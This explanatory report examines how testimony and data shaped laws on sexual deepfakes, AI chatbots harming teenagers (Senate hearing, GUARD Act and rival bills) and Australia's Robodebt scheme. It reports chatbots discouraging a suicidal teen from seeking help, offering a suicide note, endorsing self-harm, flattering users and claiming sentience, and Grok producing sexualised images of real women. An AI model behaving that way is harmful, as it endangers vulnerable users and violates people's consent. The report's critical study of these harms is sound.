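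The 2,408% figure is calculated correctly, from 1,280 spam posts in 2022 to more than 32,100 by December 2023, but it measures advertising. A few sellers posting heavily could produce that rise without any more women becoming victims. Ward presents the 400% figure as growth in deepfake abuse itself, citing the End Violence Against Women Coalition. The government used the same percentage in January 2025 but attributed it to the helpline, so the difficulty with helpline figures applies to it too. The starting number is also missing, so the 400% could describe a rise from ten cases to fifty.

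All four figures, along with the falling price of the software, are strong evidence that sexual deepfakes multiplied in these years. But they do not show what share of women had been depicted. Ordinary victim surveys would also struggle to measure this, since someone who does not know about an image cannot report it. The surveys that Ward cites measured something else. The regulator Ofcom found in 2024 that 43% of people aged 16 and over had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, but that includes fake advertisements and jokes about politicians.

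### Grok

The Data (Use and Access) Act, which makes it an offence to create sexual deepfakes, became law in June 2025. Offences in British statutes often have no effect until ministers bring them into force, and ministers did not do this for months. At the end of December, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and Grok publicly replied with the altered pictures. The government brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026.

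The estimate that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign organisation. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X over eleven days, and used an AI model to identify the sexualised ones. These made up about 65% of the sample, which is equivalent to 3 million of the 4.6 million. Unlike the earlier growth figures, this estimate used a known total and did not depend on people coming forward. With a sample that large, chance alone would shift the estimate by only about 30,000 either way.

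The Center's definition of a sexualised image affects its estimate much more than sampling error does. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudity and sexual poses, and it did not examine the requests or the original pictures. Its total therefore includes pictures of imaginary women in bikinis requested by adults, and photographs that people edited of themselves. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted in total. The two estimates use different periods and categories, and the gap between them is about forty times the Center's sampling error. Neither estimate counts crimes under the new Act, because that would require knowing who was in each picture and whether she had agreed.

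Even so, the estimates showed the scale of the problem, which no woman who found an undressed picture of herself under her own post could have known. The lower estimate was far above what individual complaints could have established in so short a time. Ministers then brought into force an offence that applies to the person who makes or requests a picture, but it does not settle what the toolmaker should be responsible for. In December 2025, before most of the Grok images appeared, ministers had announced that they would legislate against the nudification tools themselves.

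## Parents' testimony about AI chatbots in the US Congress

On 16 September 2025 three parents told a US Senate subcommittee that AI chatbots had pushed their teenage sons towards suicide or self-harm. Six weeks later senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend, lover or fictional character) for anyone under 18. A Senate committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Unlike the English campaigners against deepfakes, who had to persuade Parliament that an act was wrong, the parents did not have to persuade lawmakers that the harm was serious. The open questions were whether chatbots had caused it and how many other children they were hurting.

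### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists five witnesses. Three were parents, and all three were suing the companies they testified about.

Matthew Raine of California said that his son Adam, 16, began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. Adam killed himself in April 2025. His parents suspected bullying until they opened his phone and found the conversations, in which ChatGPT claimed to know him better than his brother did. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans for his family to find so that they would stop him, ChatGPT told him not to. It also offered to write a suicide note.

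Megan Garcia is a Florida lawyer whose son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024 at age 14. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented personalities. On his last night he asked the character what would happen if he came home to her right then, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia described sexual role play and characters that claimed to be licensed psychotherapists.

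The third parent, from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe. She said her son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months he stopped eating and washing, lost 20 pounds, had daily panic attacks and cut his arm in front of his family. At the time of the hearing he was living in a treatment centre under constant watch.

The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a charity that campaigns on children's use of technology, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Both presented research and asked for legislation. All five witnesses swore to tell "the whole truth" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

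Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, said he had invited the companies and had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, to come or send someone, but no company representative came. Senator Marsha Blackburn twice read her office telephone number into the record for any company that wanted to give its side. According to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots*, Character.AI expressed sympathy and said it had sent the committee information earlier in the year, and Meta declined to comment. Before the hearing began, OpenAI announced that it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and technology to keep under-18s off the adult version.

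### What the chat logs prove

These parents supported their memories with transcripts. Raine quoted from the conversations on Adam's phone, Garcia attached sexually explicit messages to her written statement, and Hawley displayed Doe's screenshots on posters. If the transcripts are genuine, they prove that widely sold products gave these replies to children and that the safeguards failed in these cases. Senator Amy Klobuchar, citing Raine's written testimony, noted that ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times and then continued the conversation when he ignored it.

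Before the hearing, reporters had tested Meta's chatbots and found that they would hold sexual conversations with minors. A Meta spokesman dismissed the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Sewell's and Adam's logs counter that excuse because they record real conversations, though on other companies' products.

The senators saw only excerpts, many of which lawyers had chosen for a lawsuit. Raine said that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A message urging Adam to call a hotline would probably count as a mention too, so the total doesn't show how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide. Counting that would require the whole log, sorted by what each message advised. Garcia did not have the whole log either, because Character.AI claimed that Sewell's last messages, which her lawyers had read, were trade secrets.

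No company was represented in the room, so nobody corrected mistakes. Doe said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100, which her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks". She agreed, and two other senators repeated the claim as fact. A cap on liability is not an offer of payment, and a company lawyer would have objected at once. Hawley also showed Garcia and Doe an internal Meta document that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and asked them to confirm that this had happened to their sons. He conceded that Meta was a different company but called it "the same policy", which neither mother was in a position to know.

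The parents' statements about the companies' motives need the same caution. Garcia said that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing" and had designed their products to hook children. She may well be right, but she could know this only from documents and public remarks, like anyone else. Her language also resembles the claims in the lawsuits. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims in these cases, including defective design, failure to warn, and marketing a product as suitable for children while hiding its risks. A litigant has good reason to describe her experience in those terms, which fit a remedy that lawyers already know how to use.

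### Did the chatbot cause it?

Doe discovered her son's conversations about six months after he started cutting himself. She said that a character had told him cutting felt good, and that the date of the screenshot matched the first cuts. A dated record of a specific suggestion is better evidence than a parent's impression that things went wrong after the child got the app. But her son may already have been thinking about self-harm and steered the conversation towards it.

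Raine claimed that ChatGPT changed Adam's thinking within months and "ultimately took his life". He also made a narrower claim, that Adam would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently when Adam wanted his family to find out. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, because ChatGPT's reply argued against the one step that might have brought help. But it is still a father's judgment about what would have happened, and he had just told the senators that he had no idea at the time that his son was struggling.

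In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count and the Raines' own counts can both be correct. A jury might have decided whether a chatbot caused Sewell's death, but Character.AI and Google, the defendants in Garcia's lawsuit, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others.

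More stories of this kind would not settle whether chatbots contribute to suicide, because both chatbot use and suicidal thoughts are common among teenagers. In a 2023 federal survey, 20% of American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. Even if the two were unrelated, about one teenager in seven, or more than two million people, would have done both. Lawyers could therefore find many families with a suicidal child and a chatbot log even if chatbots were harmless. The families' claims in these cases are plausible because of what the chatbots wrote in their replies.

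### How often it happens

Garcia told the senators that cases like hers were not rare and were happening in every state. She had spoken to many other parents, but because they had sought her out, she couldn't know how common such cases were. Other families had not yet connected the harm to a chatbot. On the morning of the hearing, news broke of a suit over Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died in 2023 after confiding in a Character.AI chatbot. Her parents learned of the conversations only in 2025, so no earlier count of complaints could have included her.

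Torney gave the hearing its main statistics, saying that three in four teenagers were already using AI companions and that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. The first figure comes from Common Sense Media's survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 and includes anyone who had tried a companion once. About half used one at least a few times a month. The second figure covers AI of any kind. Senator Katie Britt then merged the two, saying that three in four children used "this" and only 37% of parents were aware. A later Pew Research Center survey found a smaller gap between teenagers' use and parents' awareness, with 64% of teenagers saying they used chatbots and about half of parents saying their own teenager did. It also found that 12% of teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

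None of these surveys measures harm, but Torney's safety tests come closer to doing so. His organisation worked with Stanford Medicine to test Meta's chatbot, with testers opening accounts as 14-year-olds. When they made obvious references to suicide, the chatbot gave appropriate help in about one conversation in five. The tests show that the failure was easy to reproduce, which a single chat log can't show, but they don't show how many real children had such conversations.

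OpenAI published the first estimates of that kind on 27 October 2025. It calculated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Such small percentages mislead readers, who are used to percentages of much smaller groups, such as a town or a school.

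OpenAI defined each kind of conversation with the help of clinicians, then used automated tools to search for them in ChatGPT's traffic. It warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method greatly change the estimates. For example, if the tools wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless users, they would flag about 800,000 people by mistake, which is two-thirds of the estimate for suicidal planning. The tools probably also miss some people who never put their intentions into words. OpenAI did not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot check the estimates, and it did not give separate figures for minors.

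Even a perfect count would not establish cause. About 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, according to a federal survey, and some of them would use a popular chatbot regardless of its effect on them. The weekly figure doesn't show whether the rate among users is higher or lower. Over a year, the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning would be 0.15% if the same people appeared every week and 7.8% if different people appeared each week.

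Legislators lack the number that would be most useful to them, the share of those 1.2 million people who received a reply like the one Raine read out. OpenAI reported that its newest model behaved as clinicians wanted in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. But the company chose difficult conversations for the test, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million would not show how many people received such a reply.

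### Trials and the studies of 2026

Randomized trials can show cause because they assign people at random to use a chatbot or not. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults in 2025, but it randomized only the type of chatbot and conversation and had no group without a chatbot. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the use. In a smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults either to talk to a companion app for ten minutes a day or to play word games. After three weeks, they found no significant effect on the participants' social lives. Some trials find benefits. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth tested a therapy chatbot they had built on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and symptoms fell more among its users than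 among people on a waiting list.

These trials lasted weeks and studied adults under supervision. No ethics board would let researchers assign a suicidal 14-year-old to an unsupervised companion chatbot. The trials are also too small to reliably detect rare disasters. If a chatbot drove one user in 10,000 into a crisis, a trial of 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of seeing even one case, while the same rate among 800 million users would mean 80,000 cases. Parents' accounts of severe harm can therefore be accurate even when a trial finds none.

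In a 2026 Danish study, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 whose use might have harmed their mental health, most often by feeding delusions. The cases come from a known number of patients, but 38 is probably an undercount because clinicians rarely asked about chatbots. In *Science* the same year, Cheng and colleagues reported that leading AI models endorsed users' behaviour about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. This gives some support to the parents' claim that chatbots agree with whatever a child tells them, but the experiments did not test whether such agreement contributes to suicide.

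### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a young man from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 after a relative went to hospital with delusions that had grown during conversations with ChatGPT. The project collects people's stories through its website and runs an online support group. It had gathered nearly 300 accounts by around the end of 2025. In March 2026 *The Guardian* reported that they came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides and 90 hospital stays.

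An advocacy project collected this testimony, and the selection bias shows most clearly in its report that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. A family that has lived with bipolar disorder for ten years will probably blame the illness for a new episode, while a family that has never seen one looks for another cause and finds the group. The 60% figure could therefore be accurate for the members but far too high for everyone who becomes delusional while using a chatbot. The count of 300 is also a minimum, and the true total is unknown because most people have not heard of the project.

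The accounts gave journalists cases to report and researchers material that companies do not share. Some members also went to court. Allan Brooks, a Canadian member who had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics, sued OpenAI in November 2025. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analyzed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, some of whom the researchers reached through the project. It classified 21% of the chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. The percentage describes only these 19 volunteers, but it turns a claim such as "the chatbot made him think it was alive" into something other researchers can check.

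Most of the people in these accounts are adults, whom the bills in Congress mostly do not cover. Raine had raised this at the hearing, saying he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son.

### From the hearing to the GUARD Act

California's Senate Bill 243 was well advanced before the hearing in Washington. *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight, reported that the state senate had passed it by 28 votes to 4, with a ban on manipulating users into longer sessions. Garcia campaigned for the bill. Later amendments removed the ban, and Common Sense Media withdrew its support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter one that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors.

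SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, tell users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine, and remind them every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, a figure that parents and charities could not produce themselves.

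Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had worked together on AI since 2023. They introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, one day after OpenAI published its estimates, so the estimates can't have shaped the draft. In remarks that his office published as *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, Blumenthal said the bill had "directly resulted" from the senators' joint work, including the hearing, and named all three parents. Sponsors have good reason to thank families who are in the room, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the timing fits, and Hawley told the committee much the same. Medill, the journalism school of Northwestern University, reported that Hawley shared the families' accounts with his colleagues before the committee's 22–0 vote. Dick Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had explained earlier unanimous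 votes on children's safety similarly, saying that a distant issue felt close once "real people" described their tragedies. Experiments on legislators have tested how much stories have this effect.

The testimony explains the urgency better than the choice of remedy. Doe asked for safety tests and independent certification before release, and for the right to go to court. Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model Adam had used. Hawley closed the hearing by saying Congress should start by letting victims sue. Garcia was the only parent who asked to keep under-18s off chatbots, though Torney made a similar demand for AI companions.

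According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, the bill would ban AI companions that simulate relationships for minors, make all chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or engage in sexual conduct with them. ChatGPT started as Adam's homework helper and became his confidant, so whether the ban would have covered him depends on when a general assistant starts to count as a companion. The criminal penalties do not depend on that distinction.

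Companies reacted faster than Congress did. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month.

### Rival bills

The GUARD Act already had a rival two days before the committee voted on it. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would make companies offer "family accounts" through which parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reported that OpenAI backed the CHATBOT Act. The three families who had testified and hundreds of other signatories wrote to the committees' leaders to support the GUARD Act. Their letter did not name the CHATBOT Act, but it criticised proposals limited to the "bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support".

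The House of Representatives took a third approach with the KIDS Act, which combined twelve bills on children's online safety and passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The act requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms and to give parents controls over chatbots. Senators who favoured the Kids Online Safety Act wanted a "duty of care", a legal obligation to prevent harm, and Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

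| Measure | Rule for chatbots | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclosure, suicide procedures, right to sue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| GUARD Act | No companions for minors, criminal penalties | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0, 30 April |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts, no targeted advertising to minors | Introduced in the Senate, April |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Federal framework for safety, privacy and parental tools | Introduced in the Senate, 23 June |
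| KIDS Act | Parental controls | Passed by the House, 29 June |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards, no romance with minors or encouragement of self-harm | Introduced in the Senate, July |

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, sponsored the SAFE KIDS Act (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The committee advanced four proposals that day, at least one of which covered chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety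 Legislation Clears Panel*).

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Their best remaining chance is probably the annual defence bill, to which senators still hoped in mid-November to attach online safety measures (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). In June the White House offered to support federal child safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, if Congress blocked the states' AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). When Klobuchar asked the witnesses in September 2025 whether anyone thought it a good idea to stop the states from regulating, Garcia and Raine said no, and no witness disagreed.

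### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes money from technology companies, accepts that recent child suicides call for regulation. But in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that Congress is copying failed social media policies, such as age checks for every user and outright bans, and that a ban would take useful tools away from children. She wants chatbots to handle suicidal conversations properly and parental controls to improve. She would also let parents mark a child's device once, so that apps can identify the user as a minor without collecting identity documents.

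There is some evidence for the lost benefits. In a survey published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 90% of them called it helpful. No young people with that experience testified at the hearing. However, the survey answers show only that users were satisfied, and Adam might also have called the advice helpful.

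The families' reply on parental controls rests mostly on Doe's testimony. She had set screen time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media, but he still spent months on Character.AI. Her account shows that careful parents can't always protect their children with existing tools. It isn't evidence of how well the controls inside the chatbot that Cruz and Schatz propose would work, since she never had them. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". The families' letter objected to laws that put most of the burden on parents and children, a concern about fairness that testing the controls couldn't resolve.

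The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, also objects to the controls. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, agrees that Congress should hold hearings on minors and AI, but says the bill imposes a single set of federal rules on how teenagers may use AI. He is just as critical of the KIDS Act. That bill does not explicitly require age checks, but it makes platforms liable for users they "know" to be minors, and he thinks companies will protect themselves by asking everyone for identity documents or face scans. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties groups find the GUARD Act's language too broad.

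The other objection concerns free speech, which Character.AI had raised against Garcia in court. She told the senators that the court had so far rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's messages. Prinstein suggested that Congress regulate features that hold users' attention or make them think they are talking to a person, rather than content. Neither response addresses the privacy of adults who would have to prove their age. Parents of injured children can't be expected to have weighed this problem, so legislators will not have heard about it from them.

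### Who writes the state bills

States were passing laws while Congress was still arguing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), an NPR investigation, reports that technology companies are helping to write some of these bills and are trying to word them so that some of their key products are exempt.

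Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compares similar bills in several states and shows how much their wording can affect which children are protected. Arizona's disclosure duties cover only "an account holder who is a minor", so they don't protect a child who uses a free chatbot without registering. Hawaii's bill requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Safety advocates call such wording a loophole, because a company can have strong reason to think a user is a child and still have no duties to that child. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, has separate complaints about these provisions.

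The loophole and EFF's complaint about the KIDS Act both follow from the choice of which children a law protects. A company has a reason not to ask users' ages if the law protects only children it knows about, and a reason to check everybody's age if the law also protects children it should have recognised. Doe's son was 15 or younger when he accepted Character.AI's terms, on an app rated for 12-year-olds, so a company that believed his stated age might have known he was a minor. Under Arizona's wording, that knowledge would protect him only if he had an account.

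## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the people who disputed their debts

Under the scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government used a computer calculation between 2015 and 2019 to tell hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money. The calculation gave wrong results for people with uneven earnings, and the government had no legal authority to rely on it. The parents who testified in Washington could show what a chatbot had written but not what it had caused, whereas people who disputed a Robodebt could often prove with a few payslips that they owed nothing. An Australian Senate committee believed them in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years.

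### How the calculation worked

Australian law bases unemployment and student benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that help arrives when earnings stop. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency run by the Department of Human Services. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each person, often as a single sum for the whole tax year.

The department had compared the two sets of figures for years. According to the overview of the later Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and check each one with the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt replaced those checks with a letter telling the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the annual total, the computer divided the employer's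 figure evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging. In any fortnight where this average exceeded what a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department demanded the money back with a 10% penalty. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year.

Suppose a student works from July, when the Australian tax year begins, until December. She earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. Then the job ends, and for the other 13 fortnights she receives a $550 benefit each fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer reports $19,500 for the year, which the system spreads evenly over all 26 fortnights.

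| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,500 | $0 |
| What the system assumed | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit the system allowed | not relevant | $225 |

The last figure assumes a simplified rule under which she can earn $100 a fortnight and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. An income of $750 would reduce her benefit by $325. The system bills her for 13 times $325, which is $4,225, plus a penalty of $422.50, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The error would not have occurred if her employer had given the exact dates she worked, but employers only had to specify the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the Royal Commission, singled out students in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, because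 the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

Robodebt applied a rule written by programmers and involved no machine learning. The commission called the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, because it would keep applying the same rule until a person changed it. This made individual accounts unusually informative, since a fixed rule that bills one student wrongly will do the same to every student with the same pattern of work, whereas a chatbot that gives one user a dangerous reply may not give it to the next.

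Robodebt became a standard example of the harm that government automation can do, along with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A law limited to AI would not have applied to Robodebt, because the department needed only simple arithmetic to remove the officers who checked the files and leave recipients to disprove the debts. Australian proposals since then have therefore covered automated decisions of every kind.

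### Collecting the accounts

The Australian press published many stories of false debts around Christmas 2016. Volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, where people could describe what had happened to them and find out how to dispute a debt. In SBS's *Meet the regional mums taking on the government's automated debt recovery scheme*, one volunteer recalled having to train others when stories began to arrive in large numbers. By November 2019 the site had collected more than 1,220 stories, according to the knowledge management magazine RealKM (2019). In many of them, people said they didn't understand how the debt could have arisen and then struggled to find out how to appeal.

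A Senate committee opened an inquiry in early 2017, and the volunteers wrote a submission based on the stories. Others wrote to the committee directly. HuffPost Australia's *Centrelink 'An Unworkable Mess', Employee Tells Robodebt Inquiry* (2017) quotes a person who was "scared to spend any money" over Christmas and another who felt trapped by the review.

Such statements establish distress, but the committee also had accounts that did not depend on anyone's memory. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the committee's report, describes the cases of Michael from Brisbane, whose debt fell from $3,000 to $50 after Centrelink reviewed it, and Ian, an age pensioner, whose $7,000 debt fell to zero. The committee found such reductions common. In these cases the accused agency confirmed the witness's account, which almost never happens with testimony about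 AI.

Not everyone had the documents to disprove a debt. Centrelink's website told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings up to five years old. Some employers had closed, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The accounts that could be proved therefore came disproportionately from people who kept good records, while people with equally false debts but no payslips looked as if they owed the money.

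The #NotMyDebt website had its own selection effect. People who really did owe money had little reason to write to it, and neither did people who had moved house before the letter came or had paid out of fear. The government later refunded about 381,000 people, or roughly 310 for every story on the site.

### The government's figures

Ministers responded to the stories by citing complaint rates. In January 2017 Christian Porter, the social services minister, said that the government had sent 169,000 letters and received 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16%. That rate counted only people who had managed to lodge a complaint. The department had left the telephone number of its compliance division off the letters to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain the calculation, so few recipients could have known what to complain about. By the end of that month the department had issued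 99,404 debts calculated using income averaging, about 360 for each complaint.

Officials also said that about one letter in five led to no debt. They said, correctly, that this was not an error rate, since the first letter only asked for information. But the figure covered only people whose explanation the department had accepted, so it left out anyone with a false debt who never replied or who replied without proof. Like the complaint rate, it counted a debt as correct until the recipient proved otherwise.

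The department had better evidence in its own files. In its 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact. According to extracts from the commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this meant about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. Across the 866,857 discrepancies the government initially intended to pursue, that would be about 520,000 people. The live system did worse, with averaged debts for 76% of the people it had processed by 27 January 2017. Senior officials had these figures and continued the scheme. Volunteers with a website could not have calculated these shares, because only the department knew how many people it had processed.

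Ministers were still quoting accuracy figures in 2019. The commission concluded that Stuart Robert, then the responsible minister, had cited statistics "which he knew could not be right", according to The Conversation's *Robodebt royal commissioner makes multiple referrals for prosecution*. Robert argued that cabinet ministers have to defend government policy, but the commission replied that nothing compels them to make statements they know to be false.

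### Retaliation against critics

In February 2017 a newspaper published details of a woman's dealings with Centrelink after she had criticised the agency in another newspaper. Both the department and the office of Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had given the details to a journalist. Tudge told the commission that the purpose was to "correct the record", and that in hindsight the department, not his office, should have released the information.

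Rachelle Miller, Tudge's media adviser at the time, gave the commission a different account of the purpose of the release. She said that fewer people spoke out in the media afterwards, "which was the intention". The commission's report found that the release shut down most of the critical personal stories in the press, according to an excerpt on the blog North Coast Voices. Miller's evidence carries weight because she was describing her own office's work, and the evidence reflected badly on her. The commission found that Tudge had abused his power, and it thought this worse because a minister has so much more power than a person on benefits.

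Centrelink's files hold details of people's relationships, illnesses and income, so the threat of exposure was greatest for those with the most they wanted to keep private. Publishing accounts anonymously protects witnesses from this, but it also makes the accounts harder to check.

The government treated staff complaints little better. On 10 January 2017 Tudge learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had told a journalist that the system was producing incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes he had dictated a response that did not address incorrect debts. The worker had listed specific faults, such as counting the same income twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms. The department called the claims incorrect, although it had tacitly confirmed some of them by introducing a manual check. The government also dismissed the #NotMyDebt volunteers as scoring political points.

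### Why the accounts did not stop the scheme

The Senate committee reported in June 2017 that the scheme lacked procedural fairness at every stage, and recommended that the government put it on hold. The government did not have to comply, and it could cite a more favourable report. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had misled him. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and when he asked about this advice, senior officials falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to address this. Ministers then quoted his report to journalists, opponents and the committee.

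The department could also limit the effect of these stories by correcting debts one at a time, because each story proved only that one debt was wrong. It reduced Michael's debt from $3,000 to $50, but its computer kept averaging other people's incomes.

Recipients could challenge a decision at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling in the individual case but ignored the reasoning in other cases, although the law required officials to consider it. It could do so quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the amount of money saved, and on those measures it looked like a success.

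### What ended it

A legal argument was harder to contain because it applied to every averaged debt. In 2018 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. This time the case reached the Department of Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft, delivered in August 2018, concluded that the law did not permit the method. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

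In 2019 two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The government's own lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. Human Services then recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on the method, much as it had done with individual complaints. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and in September he advised that averaged income could not by itself support a debt. The government settled Amato's case, and the court declared that averaging was not enough to establish a debt.

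On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Other recipients started a class action the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose one of the main claims, and ministers promised refunds. The government repaid $746 million and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled the class action for $112 million in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin.

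Masterton and Amato had similar stories to hundreds of people on the #NotMyDebt website, but by suing they could make the government state its legal authority, which no witness before the Senate committee had managed. In its overview, the commission credits their two cases with finally changing the government's position. The earlier testimony probably helped keep the subject in the news and prompt lawyers to look for clients, but nobody has shown that it did, and the officials who changed the government's position were responding to legal advice.

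### The Royal Commission

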